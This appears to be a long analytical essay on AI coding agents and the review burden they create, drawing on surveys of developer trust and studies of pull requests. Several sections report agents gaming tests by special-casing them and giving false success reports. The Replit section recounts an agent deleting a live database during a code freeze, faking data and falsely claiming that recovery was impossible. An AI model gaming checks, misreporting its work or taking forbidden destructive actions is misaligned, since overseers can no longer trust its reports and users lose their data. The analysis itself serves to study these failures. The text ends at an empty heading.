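A reviewer has to recognize that a change is wrong, though not why, and this is harder when bad changes look like good ones. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, argues in *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) that the polished look of AI-written code makes bugs harder to spot.

Reviewers have long used rough signs of carelessness to decide how closely to read a change. One that fails its tests, ignores the project's style or has a one-line description probably needs more attention. These signs are useful only if bad changes show them more often than good ones, and coding agents can make almost any change pass its tests, look tidy and come with a confident description.

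Suppose the booking site's developers make 40 changes, of which four are wrong, and the tests fail on two of those four. CI stops these two, so the reviewers have to find the other two. Now suppose an agent makes the same 40 changes and sees the two failures before submitting them. The reviewers still have two wrong changes to find if the agent repairs both failures properly, but four if it special-cases the tests. CI passes all 40 changes in both cases.

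Pull request descriptions can mislead in a similar way. Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) describes receiving long accounts of what the code does, with little about the problem it is supposed to solve. A reviewer can check such an account against the code and still not know whether anybody needed the change.

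The reviewer may also be the first person to read the code. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News discussions of "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated content. Several reviewers complained that developers had not read or understood the code they submitted. In one pull request, the AI's code exited early and skipped most of the user permission checks. In another case, an agent invented external services and wrote mocks of them, so the parts fitted together although the services didn't exist. Because the posts come from discussions of AI slop, they illustrate the burden on reviewers but don't show how common it is.

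### When the number of requests doubles

Suppose the booking site's team receives 20 pull requests a day and 10% of them are wrong. The reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. Then the team adopts agents and receives 40 requests a day, with the same share wrong and the same hours for review. Each request gets half the time, and the reviewers now catch only 50%:

| | 20 requests a day | 40 requests a day |
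|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 2 | 4 |
| Caught in review | 1.4 | 2 |
| Merged although wrong | 0.6 | 2 |
| Wrong share of merged requests | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The number of requests doubles, but the number of wrong changes that get through more than triples. Volume alone would have raised that number from 0.6 to 1.2, and hurried reading accounts for the rest. To keep it at 0.6, reviewers would have to catch 85% of the wrong requests in half the time per request.

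The agents in this example are no more error-prone than the people were. If they made fewer mistakes, the team could be better off. If 3% of the 40 requests were wrong instead of 10%, that would be 1.2 requests, and 0.6 would get through review, as before. The outcome depends on whether the code improves faster than the reviewing gets worse, and few companies measure either.

### What engineers report

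LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for its AI Code Review Report 2026, and 325 of them finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports the main results in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, an article for the news site VentureBeat.

Half of the respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests were larger. Forty-five percent said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had become slower for 38% of respondents and faster for 25%.

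Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood a change's intent without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. If a change games the tests, checking that it runs and passes them adds almost nothing to what CI already does. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

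The survey's sponsor benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up with review, and engineers who feel overloaded may be more likely to respond. The answers are also impressions, and many respondents had no figures to consult, since only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users and 24% said it tracks no review metrics.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses better data, though from only one mid-sized software company. The company's records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

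| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers could have reached it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the pull requests grew larger. AI accounts for only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

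The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The number of pull requests with no human review grew ninefold, more than the percentages in the table suggest, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were about 310, of which roughly 99 had none.

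Reviewers who did read the AI's work took longer over it. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably wasn't spent on repairs. But the labels weren't assigned at random, and developers may have given agents work that was harder to review for other reasons.

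Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. This is the best evidence against the pessimistic reading of the booking example. If the extra code had been much worse, or the thinner review had let many more serious faults through, developers would probably have undone more of it.

### What reverts miss

A wrong change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than patch it. Faults in code that games its tests are hard to notice. If a developer had merged the special-cased leap-year line in 2025, nobody would have had a reason to revert it before bookings for February 2028 came in. The silent fallback for dollar payments would have worked until the access key expired, and by then the site's developers would have wanted to repair the feature rather than remove it.

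The share of merged requests that developers revert can also stay flat while the number of faults rises. In the booking example, suppose developers at first revert half of the wrong changes that get through, or 0.3 of the 18.6 requests merged each day. After the volume doubles, they revert only 30% of the wrong changes, or 0.6 of 38 requests, because agents have made patching easier. The share is 1.6% both times, but the number of wrong changes left in the code each day rises from 0.3 to 1.4.

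He and his colleagues also looked at bug fixes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the records don't show whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in that repository than a new feature. This check leaves out fixes by colleagues and problems found later. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out harm that develops more slowly.

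The company was also close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

### Whether agents make reviewers less careful

Reviewers may read less of each change because they have more changes to review, or because they have come to trust agents. Two studies of the same collection of public pull requests suggest different explanations.

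*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Agents seemed to have only one large effect, which was to make pull request descriptions 76.8% longer. Testing habits improved slightly, and developers' own coding effort didn't fall.

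Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They split each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the requests in the first group and 42.4% in the last, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rates are low because many reviews contain only comments. Meanwhile, approval of human-written requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, that figure should have risen too.

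Awan's design is better suited than Yu's to finding out whether agents caused the change, because it includes repositories without agents. In Yu's comparison, if developers gave their routine changes to agents, the remaining human pull requests may have been harder to approve. Yu and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and a sensible reviewer would approve better code more often and with fewer comments. But Awan's "wider trends" may include AI, since developers in the comparison group could have used tools that left no visible mark on their pull requests.

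Some of the decline in review comes from a small number of accounts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. It found a review rate of about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI, and a rate typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of requests had much lower rates, below 30%. An ordinary developer who uses an agent may therefore get about as much review as before.

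### Agents that review agents' code

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Most of these organisations probably have people review it too, since 82% of respondents reported manual review of most or all AI code. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review partly replaced human review, and late in the study period the company began approving some changes automatically.

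An automated reviewer can make up for hurried human reading if it catches what people miss. In the booking example with 40 requests, two wrong changes get past the human reviewers each day. An agent that catches 70% of these would bring the number back down to 0.6 a day. An agent that catches 70% of *all* wrong changes might help much less, because people may have already found many of the ones it catches.

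There is some reason to expect such overlap when the coding agent and the reviewer run the same model. A model that misunderstood the discount rule when writing the code may misunderstand the rule again when reviewing the code. It may also accept a passing suite and a confident work report as evidence. Greenblatt found that the first agent's write-up often misled reviewing agents. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst quoted by Kerner, supports AI review but wouldn't let the agent that generated the code be its final validator.

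Human checks on automated reviewers often catch false alarms but not the faults that the reviewer missed. In the survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags. To find the faults it doesn't flag, someone also has to read a sample of the changes it passed.

Responsibility is also unclear. The survey asked who is accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. Among respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

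### Why volunteers bear the cost

In a company, the same employer pays for both writing and reviewing the code. If an author keeps submitting code that wastes colleagues' time, a manager can intervene. The author will usually still work there when the code breaks.

An open-source project has much less control over who contributes than a company does. A stranger can produce a large pull request by giving an agent one sentence, while a volunteer needs an hour or more to find out whether it is right. If the volunteer merges it, the project must maintain the code for years, and the contributor may never return. The contributor benefits immediately from a line on a public profile. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, suspects that a substantial part of the recent increase in these pull requests comes from people who don't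 use the software but want to impress employers. Neil says it is now easy to have an agent pick the projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes.

Lamb says some contributors have submitted more than ten pull requests to DataFusion in a day. When he comments on a request, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes, so he is effectively prompting somebody else's agent when it would be less trouble to prompt one himself. Helping newcomers used to be worth the effort because the project needed people to write code and some of them stayed. Now long-standing contributors can wait weeks for his review, and larger projects progress more slowly than he would like.

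Correct submissions also take time to review. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) discusses security reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Some of the long AI-assisted reports identify real problems, so Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, doesn't count them as slop. But they can run to hundreds of repetitive lines, and someone has to read them to find the problem.

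Not every project sees a surge in pull requests. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined open-source repositories before and after they adopted AI, and found no reliable change in the number of pull requests opened or merged, and no broad decline in code quality. But the study measures change from the date each project adopted AI, and outsiders can send AI-written pull requests to projects that have never used it.

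### Why projects turn agents' requests down

Two studies examined pull requests that projects had closed without merging. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, started from 33,596 requests by five agents, of which projects merged 71.5%, and sorted 600 of the rejected ones by hand. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes. Projects had merged 65.0% of 8,106 fixes, and the researchers sorted 326 of those they had closed. The categories don't match exactly, but the main ones are comparable:

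| Reason for closing the request | All kinds of change (600) | Bug fixes (326) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it, or it lapsed | 38.0% | 13.8% |
| Another request covered the same work | 23.7% | 22.1% |
| It failed tests, builds or deployment | 16.5% | 23.3% |
| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 5.7% | 15.3% |

Most of the rejections in the first column are weak evidence of the code's quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) gives the same caution, based on a hand inspection of 717 requests, and adds that some requests were merged only because reviewers had asked for changes or made them. Projects also reject some requests for being too large, and in the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), all of those came from agents.

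The failed checks in the third row take less of reviewers' time, because CI finds these errors without a human reader. The incorrect changes in the last row are more relevant here. In one bug fix, an agent tried to make a program handle division by zero consistently, and the reviewers decided the fix was invalid. A reviewer of the web-scraping tool Firecrawl wrote that an agent's changes to a billing test were entirely wrong. Neither team reports how many of the incorrect changes had passed CI, so the last row can't show how often maintainers caught plausible code that the tests had missed.

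Samples of rejected pull requests also leave out the most successful test gaming, because if nobody notices that an agent has special-cased a test, the project merges the change. The maintainers who reviewed benchmark patches would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, which suggests that careful reading finds many problems that CI doesn't. But these maintainers had agreed to read every patch, and a volunteer with a long queue may not read them all.

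### Spam and test gaming

Complaints about AI contributions often confuse low-effort pull requests with test gaming. The contributor of a low-effort pull request hasn't checked the code or doesn't care whether the project needs it, but the code may still be correct. Test gaming is a flaw in the code itself, and even a conscientious regular contributor can submit a gamed fix after reading the agent's report and seeing the tests pass.

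Baltes and colleagues also separate slop from spam, since spam serves a commercial or criminal interest and slop can come from people who mean well. Neither term indicates whether the code games its tests. Most of the burden maintainers describe comes from volume, duplication and long texts, and would remain even if no agent gamed a test. Test gaming adds to this burden by making CI less useful for sorting the review queue.

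The distinction matters for remedies. A cap on open requests reduces the first problem directly, but affects the second only by giving reviewers more time for each remaining request.

### Limits, bans and conditional welcomes

Projects have mostly responded by restricting who may contribute, how much, or with what tools. DataFusion limited the number of open pull requests. The curl project ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting security flaws, after AI-generated reports took up the maintainers' time without producing valid findings. ESLint, a popular JavaScript linter, ended a programme that paid contributors. In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) links that decision to AI's effect on collaboration and lists the programming language Rust and the game engine Godot among the projects tightening their rules.

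Some projects refuse AI-generated work altogether. The website Open Source Says No listed 22 of them in November 2026, with quotations from their policies. The web engine Servo accepts no content from language models, and the photo manager immich asks people not to open pull requests generated with one. The stb code libraries project refuses bug reports analysed with AI as well as AI-generated code. The search engine meilisearch's ban covers only *external* contributions, so its own developers can still use the tools. The project may object less to AI-written code than to code from people it can't hold responsible.

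A ban on AI contributions relies largely on contributors' honesty. The reviewers in Baltes's sample often felt sure a text came from an AI but couldn't prove it. A ban can still save time, because a maintainer who suspects AI can close the pull request by citing the policy instead of arguing about the code.

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, has also changed its tools. Since February 2026, maintainers have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has given permission to change its code. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) recommends turning them off for projects that want to publish code without managing contributions. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, June 2026) presents limits on pull requests as a way to manage the volume.

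Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that such limits address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust. The malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects lack review capacity and careful management of permissions. Those attacks were deliberate, but the limits have the same weakness against gamed code, because a trusted contributor's agent can special-case a test as easily as a stranger's.

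Many projects accept agents' work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects merged 475 of 567 pull requests written with an agent (83.8%) and 516 of 567 human ones (91.0%), and spent about as long on both. These rates, like the 71.5% in the larger sample, probably include many requests from a project's own developers, so they don't show how often projects merge requests from strangers.

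Lamb welcomes contributions, but with conditions. He gives priority to people who use the software, because they can recognise a useful change, judge what their agent produced and have a reason to keep working on it until it is correct. Next he favours earlier contributors, pull requests that other contributors have already approved, and people whose GitHub accounts are more than a year old and show a reasonable history. He thinks most newcomers mean well, and admits that they now need a track record to get the reviews that would give them one.

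## Developers' trust in AI coding tools

Lamb uses a contributor's track record to decide whose pull requests to read first. Developers make a similar judgement about their agents, and several surveys have asked how much they trust them. One of the largest is the annual Developer Survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers. The latest edition came out in October 2026 and drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of these respondents, 14,304 described how far they trust the output of AI tools and agents at work:

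| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust and reports an increase from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. Most of this increase probably comes from the change in the question. Respondents rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust in 2025, but chose the conditions under which they trust AI in 2026. A developer who would have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could easily choose the first answer in the table.

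According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work, and 58.1% use AI to write or improve tests. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people with coding assistants or agents use them daily. But only 20% use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

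### The fall in trust in 2025

The two previous surveys used the same question about trust in the *accuracy* of AI output. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 43% of respondents trusted it and 30% distrusted it. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
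| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a different figure for 2025, with trust falling from 40% to 29%. Those numbers match only the "somewhat trust" row, so they seem to leave out the few people who trust AI highly. The company's chief executive gave roughly the same numbers in a McKinsey interview, *Building trust to scale AI*. The full table supports 33%, not 29% or 31%.

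Some of the fall in trust may come from a change in who answered the question. In 2024, 37,302 people answered it, which is close to the number who already used AI tools. In 2025, almost as many people answered it as answered the question about whether they used AI at all, so non-users, who made up 21.5% of respondents, seem to have answered it too.

If every non-user distrusted AI, 42% of users would trust it and 31% would distrust it, almost the same as the 43% and 30% in 2024. If 60% of non-users distrusted AI and 10% trusted it, 39% of users would trust it and 42% would distrust it. Trust among users could therefore have fallen by anywhere from about one percentage point to ten.

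The overall trust figure also depends on which countries respondents come from. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), trust ranges from 56% in India to 22% in Germany. If Indian developers replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points even if no one's opinion changed. The sample also isn't random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so its regular users are more likely to take part.

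Trust in agents may have improved since then. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026, in which 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. The share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57% to 47%.

### Surveys that set a different bar

Other surveys give very different numbers, partly because they ask about different degrees of trust. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. Sonar sells automated code review, so it benefits if developers worry about AI code. In *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?*, Hanford (2026) restated the 96% figure as distrust, which is a much stronger claim. Even a developer who expects the code to be right 95% of the time doesn't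 fully trust it. Similarly, 97% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 didn't "highly trust" AI, but only 46% distrusted it.

Google also sells AI coding tools, and its research team DORA runs its own survey. Global Finance's *Developers On AI* reports that in the 2025 survey, 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", and 30% trusted it only a little or not at all. In 2024, DORA asked about trust in the quality of AI-generated code, and 24% again chose the top two categories. High trust therefore stayed level in DORA's surveys while overall trust fell in Stack Overflow's. The wording isn't identical, but this is another reason to doubt that trust collapsed in 2025.

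Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a more independent survey, covered opinions of AI in general and collected 5,463 responses between July and September. About half of those who gave an overall opinion of AI were positive and about 40% were negative. Some of the negative opinions may reflect fears about jobs rather than bad code. Over a quarter of respondents thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and developers who fear for their jobs may dislike a tool more if it is accurate.

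### Accuracy and honesty

Trust in accuracy is confidence that the code or answer is right. Trust in honesty is confidence that the agent's account of its work is true, including its account of what failed. (An agent can also give a false account by mistake, so a lack of honesty in this sense doesn't imply an intention to deceive.) Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks for the booking site:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
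|---|---|---|
| Correct, and reported as done | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong, and reported as unfinished or doubtful | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong, but reported as done | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong share of reported successes | 2.4% | 5.0% |

Agent B is more accurate, but its reports of success are wrong about twice as often as Agent A's. A developer could reasonably trust Agent B's code more than Agent A's but trust its reports less. The site's developers would have more work to redo with Agent A, but they would know where most of it was.

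None of these surveys isolates test gaming or separates trust in an agent's code from trust in its report of its work. Stack Overflow's questions about "output" could cover both, but respondents may have thought only of the code.

The list of frustrations in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had no option for weakened tests, false reports or unrequested edits. The most common choice, selected by 66% of respondents, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% chose the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code. Respondents could choose more than one.

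A developer could call code "almost right" whether the model made an ordinary mistake, such as treating every fourth year as a leap year, or gamed the tests by special-casing the dates in them. Developers also can't report frustration with a special case they haven't noticed.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

Developers can benefit from a coding agent they don't trust. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand, while asking an agent for it and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the result is wrong, the developer writes the function by hand. When 30% of results are wrong, the average time is 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes. The agent saves time on average as long as fewer than 75% of its results are wrong, so a developer who distrusts it may still use it every day.

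The answers that agent users gave in the 2025 survey fit this explanation. About 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive, but only 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code.

Average trust among users can also fall when people who are more sceptical start using AI. AI use rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). If 43% of the 2024 users trusted AI and only 10% of the newcomers did, the average would drop to 36% without anybody losing trust. Some newcomers may have had little choice, such as those at the company that set a target of doubling its output with AI.

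The time saved in the example depends on whether 15 minutes is enough to find every wrong result. If the developer checks the function only by running tests that the agent has gamed, they will keep the wrong function and have to deal with the consequences later.

### What developers check

In Sonar's survey, only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Since 96% don't fully trust the code, at least 48% neither fully trust it nor always check it, provided both figures cover the same people. That isn't necessarily careless, because some code is a throwaway script, and a developer who skips even one check in fifty doesn't "always" check.

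BetaNews' *Developers more productive with AI but only 18 percent fully trust it* reports that a higher share, 62%, always verify generated code manually. The LeadDev survey's figure was higher still, but it also counted review by colleagues and didn't require checking every change. All three figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. At the company that doubled its output, merge records showed that human review became less common.

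Developers are more cautious about what agents may do unsupervised. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. These limits can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they do little to prevent code that special-cases a test, because the agent can write such code while doing the work the user approved.

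The largest group of respondents in the 2026 survey trusts AI output when it is easy to verify. This is sensible if the verification is independent of the agent. But Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often rely on passing tests. More than half of developers now also use AI to write or improve tests. Test gaming makes wrong code look easy to verify, so it could mislead developers who look for easy verification as well as those who trust AI too readily.

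### Calibrated trust when failures are rare

A developer's trust is *well calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right. When a developer is 90% confident in the agent's work, about 90% of that work should be correct. If an agent usually reports success, developers need to know what share of those reported successes are wrong. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, gets 30 wrong and reports failure on 10 of those. It reports success on the other 990, of which 20 (about 2%) are wrong, so a well-calibrated developer would be 98% confident in each reported success.

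A developer who is 98% confident that a piece of code is correct may still save time by checking it. If a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of faults, it has a 1.6% chance of catching one. It therefore saves time on average if a missed fault would take more than 10 / 0.016 = 625 minutes, or a little over ten hours, to deal with. A wrong exchange rate in payment code could easily take that long, while a wrong colour in a prototype wouldn't, so a developer can be equally confident in both and check only the payment code.

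The 2% fault rate is hard to learn from experience. A developer who accepts 50 reported successes has a 36% chance of seeing no faults, even if every fault eventually comes to light. If only half do, the chance is about 61%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the developer would need to check roughly 150 results thoroughly and find no faults. Few people keep such a record, and a new version of the model may make it out of date.

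Failures also lower trust only when people notice them. Users express more dissatisfaction in sessions where they catch a false report, but one they miss leaves their trust intact or even raises it. An agent that became better at hiding its failures would probably score higher in trust surveys, so a rise in trust isn't evidence that test gaming has declined.

Developers can better judge how much to trust an agent by assessing each of its claims separately instead of trusting or distrusting the agent as a whole. An admission of failure deserves more confidence than a claim of success, as the reports in *AgentSWE* showed. A claim that a particular test passed on the final code, backed by the test's output, also deserves more confidence than a claim that a feature such as dollar payments now works.

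## Users who cannot read the code

Many people who build software with agents can't check an agent's claims by reading the code, as a developer could. They practise *vibe coding*, in which the user describes software to an agent and accepts the code with little or no reading. Some programmers choose to work this way, but people who can't program have no alternative. According to Platformer, a user of the service Replit types a sentence, and an agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the application. The agent that writes the code therefore also tests it and reports the result.

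Suppose a hotel owner who has never programmed asks a coding agent to build a page where guests can see their bookings. The owner logs in as a test guest, sees the right booking and reads in the agent's report that the page works. But the page's address ends in the booking number, and any guest who changes 1041 to 1042 sees another guest's name, phone number and dates.

A developer could notice that the code never checks whose booking it is, or that the agent's only test logs in as the right guest. The owner can't notice either problem, or a silent fallback, because their only evidence is the screen and the report, and here both look right.

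### Faults that don't show on the screen

DAPLab's tests of AI-built applications, published in January 2026, show which faults a user who can't read the code might see. The lab tested Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit and finished in November 2025, so the models are about a year old. It sorted the failures into nine patterns, but didn't classify the patterns by whether users would see them. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from the lab's examples.

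| Pattern | Example | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout that doesn't match the request | A calendar shows its days in one long column | Yes |
| Losing track of what the user has done | A to-do list ends up in the wrong order after the user moves a task | Usually |
| Wrong business rules | A shop applies a discount to the wrong items | Only by checking the sums |
| Data errors | The agent looks up a record by the wrong identifier | Only if the result is missing or odd |
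| Failed connections to outside services | A journal app shows a fixed text in place of a summary | Only if the text seems wrong |
| Security faults | Ordinary users get answers from private administrators' code | No |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same set-up code | No, until someone updates only one copy |
| Poor knowledge of the codebase | The agent writes its own version of a standard tool | No |
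| Suppressed errors | The page says "Generating…" forever | The delay, but not its cause |

A user who tries only a few cases can easily miss several of the nine failure patterns that DAPLab describes. DAPLab calls vibe-coding bugs silent and contrasts them with traditional bugs, which it says cause visible crashes. That overstates the difference, because some of its own examples are obvious and traditional software also has silent bugs.

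The shop, for example, should take 10% off the whole order when the total is over $40. The agent's code instead takes 10% off each *item* that costs more than $40. An owner who tests the shop with one $50 item sees the correct price of $45, but a customer who buys two $30 items pays $60 instead of $54. The error could easily be an ordinary misunderstanding of the rule, and the owner would find it only by testing the right combination of items.

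### Whether non-programmers catch mistakes

People without technical training can find some faults in an agent's work, but not reliably. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight data analyses by an AI model. Participants read an explanation of each analysis but didn't see the code. Virk and Liu made sure the explanations matched the code, so participants had better information than a false work report would give them. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best participants earned a bonus.

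Even so, no flaw was obvious to everyone, and some that could lead to bad business decisions escaped all ten participants. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In a second survey of 18 people, eight of nine noticed when the explanation listed the AI's steps separately. Only four of nine noticed when the list also included alternatives to each step, perhaps because the extra technical text distracted them.

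These are small samples, and the model, Llama 3.1, is old. Virk and Liu also didn't test experts, so their results don't show how much better a programmer or data analyst would have done.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, did compare people with different levels of experience, though they asked about habits instead of testing how many faults people could find. They surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who all practised vibe coding. The three groups gave similar opinions of the code's quality, and all recognised that it can look right while hiding problems. They differed more in what they did about it:

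- About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it. Only the non-developers included people who never do.
- Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the agent again when something failed, instead of debugging the code themselves.
- On a five-point scale, the typical non-developer agreed (4) that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code. The typical novice was neutral (3), and the typical professional disagreed (2).

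Practice seems to matter more than which group a person belongs to. Group no longer predicted these habits once the researchers accounted for how much people used these tools and how much they coded without them. People who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often. The answers are self-reported, and about a quarter of the participants the researchers could match had described their experience differently four weeks earlier.

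Asking the agent to try again can work, but it gives the user no independent evidence that the fault is fixed. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier study in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the prompt. If the errors then stop, the user still doesn't know whether the agent repaired the fault or hid the message.

Users who know some programming may also struggle to understand the code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) cites a study in which introductory programming students succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that required them to understand AI-written code.

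### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin spent more than 100 hours using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. On 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he posted that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test.

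The agent then deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes. SaaStr says that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change the code. The agent could access the live data because Replit used one database for both development and the live app. SaaStr hadn't realised this, and a user without technical training probably wouldn't think to ask about it.

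The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself and said he would now challenge such a claim. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and stopped trying to recover the data, the false claim could have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

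Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit gave the agent that documentation, announced separate databases for development and live use, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

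Today, according to Replit's documentation, the agent can read the live database but can't modify it. Changes to the database's structure still reach the live version when the user publishes an update. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and asks for approval, but users may not understand what they are approving. For example, if the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the new name, the live data in that table is lost.

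The incident clearly involved a false report and overreach, but it may not have involved test gaming. Nothing in either account suggests that deleting the database made a test pass. The false claim about recovery may have been a guess, since the agent lacked the documentation. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause. The fake data and the false claim about the unit test come closer to gaming, but Lemkin's posts don't establish what the agent did to the test or whether it ran it.

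### Security faults in live applications

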